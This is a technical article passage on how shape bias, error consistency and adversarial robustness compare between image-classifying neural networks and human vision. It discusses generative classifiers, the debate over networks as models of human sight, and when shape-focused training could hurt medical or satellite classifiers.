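The adversarially trained networks were again more shape-biased but less robust to random damage. Rotating photographs by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

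### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Two observers with high accuracy will agree on most images even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both observers are right about an image or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 95 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If they share three of their five errors, they disagree on only four images, so their observed agreement is 0.96 and their error consistency is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.58. If they share no errors, they still agree on 90 images, but their error consistency is −0.05. If they share all five errors, it is 1.

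Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the table, makes the least human-like errors. Adversarial training made errors more human-like but lowered accuracy. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, error consistency between people and even the best of the 52 models was only about half of that between one person and another.

On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were more robust than the models, and the more accurate models made more human-like errors. Four of these five sets remove natural texture or make it misleading, so we would most expect human-like use of shape to help on them. On the other twelve sets, the best models beat people, and the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

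Copying people exactly would also limit accuracy. Only two models beat the human average, so it lies between CLIP's 70.8% and ViT-L's 73.3%. A model that answered exactly as people do would therefore score at least 9 points below Noisy Student.

### Image generators with a human shape bias

Two years later, some models reached a human-level shape bias. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three systems that make pictures from written descriptions into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the team added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each class, guided by a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer was the class with the smallest average error:

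error for class y = average of w(t) × ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y)‖²

Here x is the original picture, xₜ is the picture with noise added at level t, and x̃(xₜ, y) is the version restored using the description of class y. The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), so it falls from 0.50 at a noise level of 0.1 to 0.03 at 0.5. The third system, Parti, builds pictures piece by piece and can directly calculate a picture's probability given each description.

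The team used the same 17 test sets. The table includes ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one description per class | 0.80 | 55 | 0.26 |
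| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 0.57 | 71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-L | 0.42 | 73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 0.57 | 57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 0.78 | 43 | 0.18 |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion combined a human-level shape bias with nearly human accuracy, even though neither was trained to classify. But Parti had almost the same shape bias as Stable Diffusion and was only 2 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Across the ten rows, shape bias has a rank correlation of 0.56 with error consistency but only 0.18 with accuracy. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few rows and some models appear more than once.

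The two noise-trained rows are more informative because they share an architecture with the ordinary ResNet-50. Jaini and colleagues trained the network on photographs with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. Shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.57, but accuracy on altered images rose by only one percentage point, even though training lasted more than three times as long. Adding noise at test time as well raised shape bias to 0.78 and cut accuracy to 43%. The extra noise probably hid texture more than shape, so shape bias rose even though the network recognised fewer objects.

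CLIP shows a similar split between accuracy and shape bias. Using 80 descriptions per class instead of one raised its accuracy by 16 points and lowered its shape bias from 0.80 to 0.57. The paper's detailed results list both versions as the same network, so the change in wording alone seems to have caused both shifts.

Jaini and colleagues suggest that removing noise teaches a model to attend to coarse structure, because the restored pictures usually lacked texture. Across 60 models, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy on blurred images was 0.59. Image size may also have contributed to Imagen's shape-bias score, since the team shrank its pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, which discards fine texture. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion used 512 × 512 pictures and still scored 0.93.

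All three generators had a human-level shape bias, but they were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated objects. They are also too slow for practical use because they have to evaluate every possible class separately.

### What a match with human behaviour proves

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that matching human answers doesn't show that a network works as people do. A digital clock perfectly predicts the reading of a mechanical clock, though the two have entirely different mechanisms. In one experiment they describe, researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, and networks learned to classify the photographs by those patches. When the patches were in certain positions, these networks' internal activity resembled activity in monkeys' visual cortex as closely as ordinary networks' activity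 did.

Bowers and colleagues therefore want controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, and they cite the cue-conflict test approvingly as an example. But another of their examples casts doubt on whether a trained shape bias lasts. People and networks learned to classify unfamiliar objects that differed in shape and in one other feature, such as the colour of a segment. People relied on shape, while a ResNet-50 with a trained shape bias relied on the other feature, even after researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers.

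The experiment shows that a preference learned on one set of labels may not carry over to the next. The fine-tuned network in the 2018 stylized-training experiments likewise lost its extra shape bias after more training on ordinary photographs. This matters because engineers often adapt an existing network to a new task. Bowers and colleagues take the result as evidence that the difference between people and networks doesn't come from their training histories, but that goes too far, because the experiment tried only certain histories.

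Wichmann and Geirhos agree that networks are "promising—but not yet adequate" models of human object recognition, but they judge a model by its purpose. A model that predicts human answers well may explain less than a simpler model that predicts them poorly. To show how much people and networks still differ, they propose a thought experiment. One could assemble a set of images that people find easy and networks get wrong, such as photographs altered by an attack, and a set of distorted images that networks classify well and people don't. Neither set could exist if people and networks recognised images in the same way.

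The two sides disagree more about whether differences between models and people will last. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, reply to Bowers and colleagues that any such difference is a "snapshot in time". Models have since matched people on shape bias and on distorted images, which supports their view. But a model that matches people on one measure can still differ from them on others. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* examines images made to produce the same activity in a network as a natural image does. People often can't recognise these images, and training the networks on stylized images didn't make them any easier to recognise.

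*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* gives another example. People's brains tend to group objects that look like animals with real animals, while networks group the lookalikes with other objects. A network trained on stylized images still grouped them with other objects. Its internal representation correlated at 0.52 with a model of this grouping and at 0.07 with a model of the human grouping.

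For an engineer, a different mechanism matters only if it causes failures. The clock argument is therefore a stronger objection to networks as theories of human vision than to networks as classifiers. It still matters in practice, because a network that matches people on 17 kinds of altered image may fail on an eighteenth if it uses different cues.

### Training networks to look where people look

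Fel and colleagues tried to get classifiers to use the same parts of an image that people use, instead of copying people's preference for shape. They took their data from two online games in which players reveal the parts of a photograph they think will help a partner name the object. The larger game, ClickMe, supplied maps of these parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players mostly chose parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

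For each network, the team mapped how strongly each pixel affected its answer and correlated this map with the human one. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between two groups of people, to get an alignment score. The best of the 84 networks had a correlation of 0.25, or 38% alignment. The most accurate network, at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%, no better than a BagNet limited to small patches. Beyond a certain accuracy, better classifiers tended to be less aligned with people.

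The partner in ClickMe was a neural network, so players may have learned to reveal what helps a machine. But the trade-off also appeared in the smaller game, where both players were people. It appeared again in an experiment that gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal.

The team then added a penalty to training, which they call the neural harmonizer:

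training loss = classification loss + λ × (difference between network and human maps, summed over several scales) + penalty on large weights

Networks trained this way were more aligned with people and more accurate than the same architectures with ordinary training, so human-like attention need not reduce clean accuracy. Neither result measures robustness, however. The penalty rescales both maps to a standard size before comparing them, so it rewards a network for being sensitive in the right places but not for being less sensitive overall. A network could attend to a cat's face, as people do, and still change its answer when an attacker alters a few pixels there.

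### Robust networks that disagree with people

Robust networks might still have human-like vision, even if the reverse isn't true. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The networks were robust by the usual standard, as they scored 42% to 62% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

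The team used an image generator to search for pictures that two networks would label differently, for example with one confidently answering "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures, and ten people chose between the two answers for each. On pictures made to make it disagree with another network, each network agreed with people 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85 to 87% of the time.

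The design guarantees an average score of 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always give opposite answers, so whenever one agrees with a person, the other doesn't. The scores near 50% are therefore less damning than they sound. The more informative result is that none of the four networks stood out as more human-like than the others.

A better test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so robust training leaves a gap, at least on pictures chosen to be contentious. This complements the 2025 finding by Hoak and colleagues that similarity to human behaviour accounts for little of the variation in accuracy under attack.

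Lu and colleagues' developmental visual diet is the most promising recent attempt to make image classifiers more robust by imitating people, but it copies how human sight develops, not just the human preference for shape.

### When the surface carries the answer

Some classifiers need to tell apart things with much the same outline. A field of wheat and a field of grass, for example, can have identical boundaries. A dermatologist looks at a mole's colour and surface pattern as well as its border. Stylized training would repaint the mole with random brushwork but keep the label "melanoma", teaching the network to ignore some of the evidence for that label.

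Training a network to rely on shape can lower its accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way, and its top-five accuracy on 200 ImageNet classes was 73.9%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Their shape-biased and texture-biased networks did well on quite different classes. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) reports that as shape bias rises, accuracy falls more on fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's dog breeds, than on broad categories.

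Evidence from medical images is less direct. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* tested networks on images with the lesions' texture removed but their edges kept. Transformers lost much less accuracy than convolutional networks, so they seem to make more use of a lesion's outline. The experiment did not train any network towards shape, so it can't show whether shape training would help or harm a diagnosis. Shape training is probably riskier for satellite classifiers, since the study of cue use across image types found that they depend more on texture than classifiers of everyday photographs do.

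To test this directly, researchers could train one skin-lesion classifier on ordinary images and another on stylized ones, then compare their diagnostic accuracy on clean photographs and on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Training for shape bias would be worthwhile only if the accuracy gained on photographs from unfamiliar cameras outweighed any accuracy lost on clean ones.
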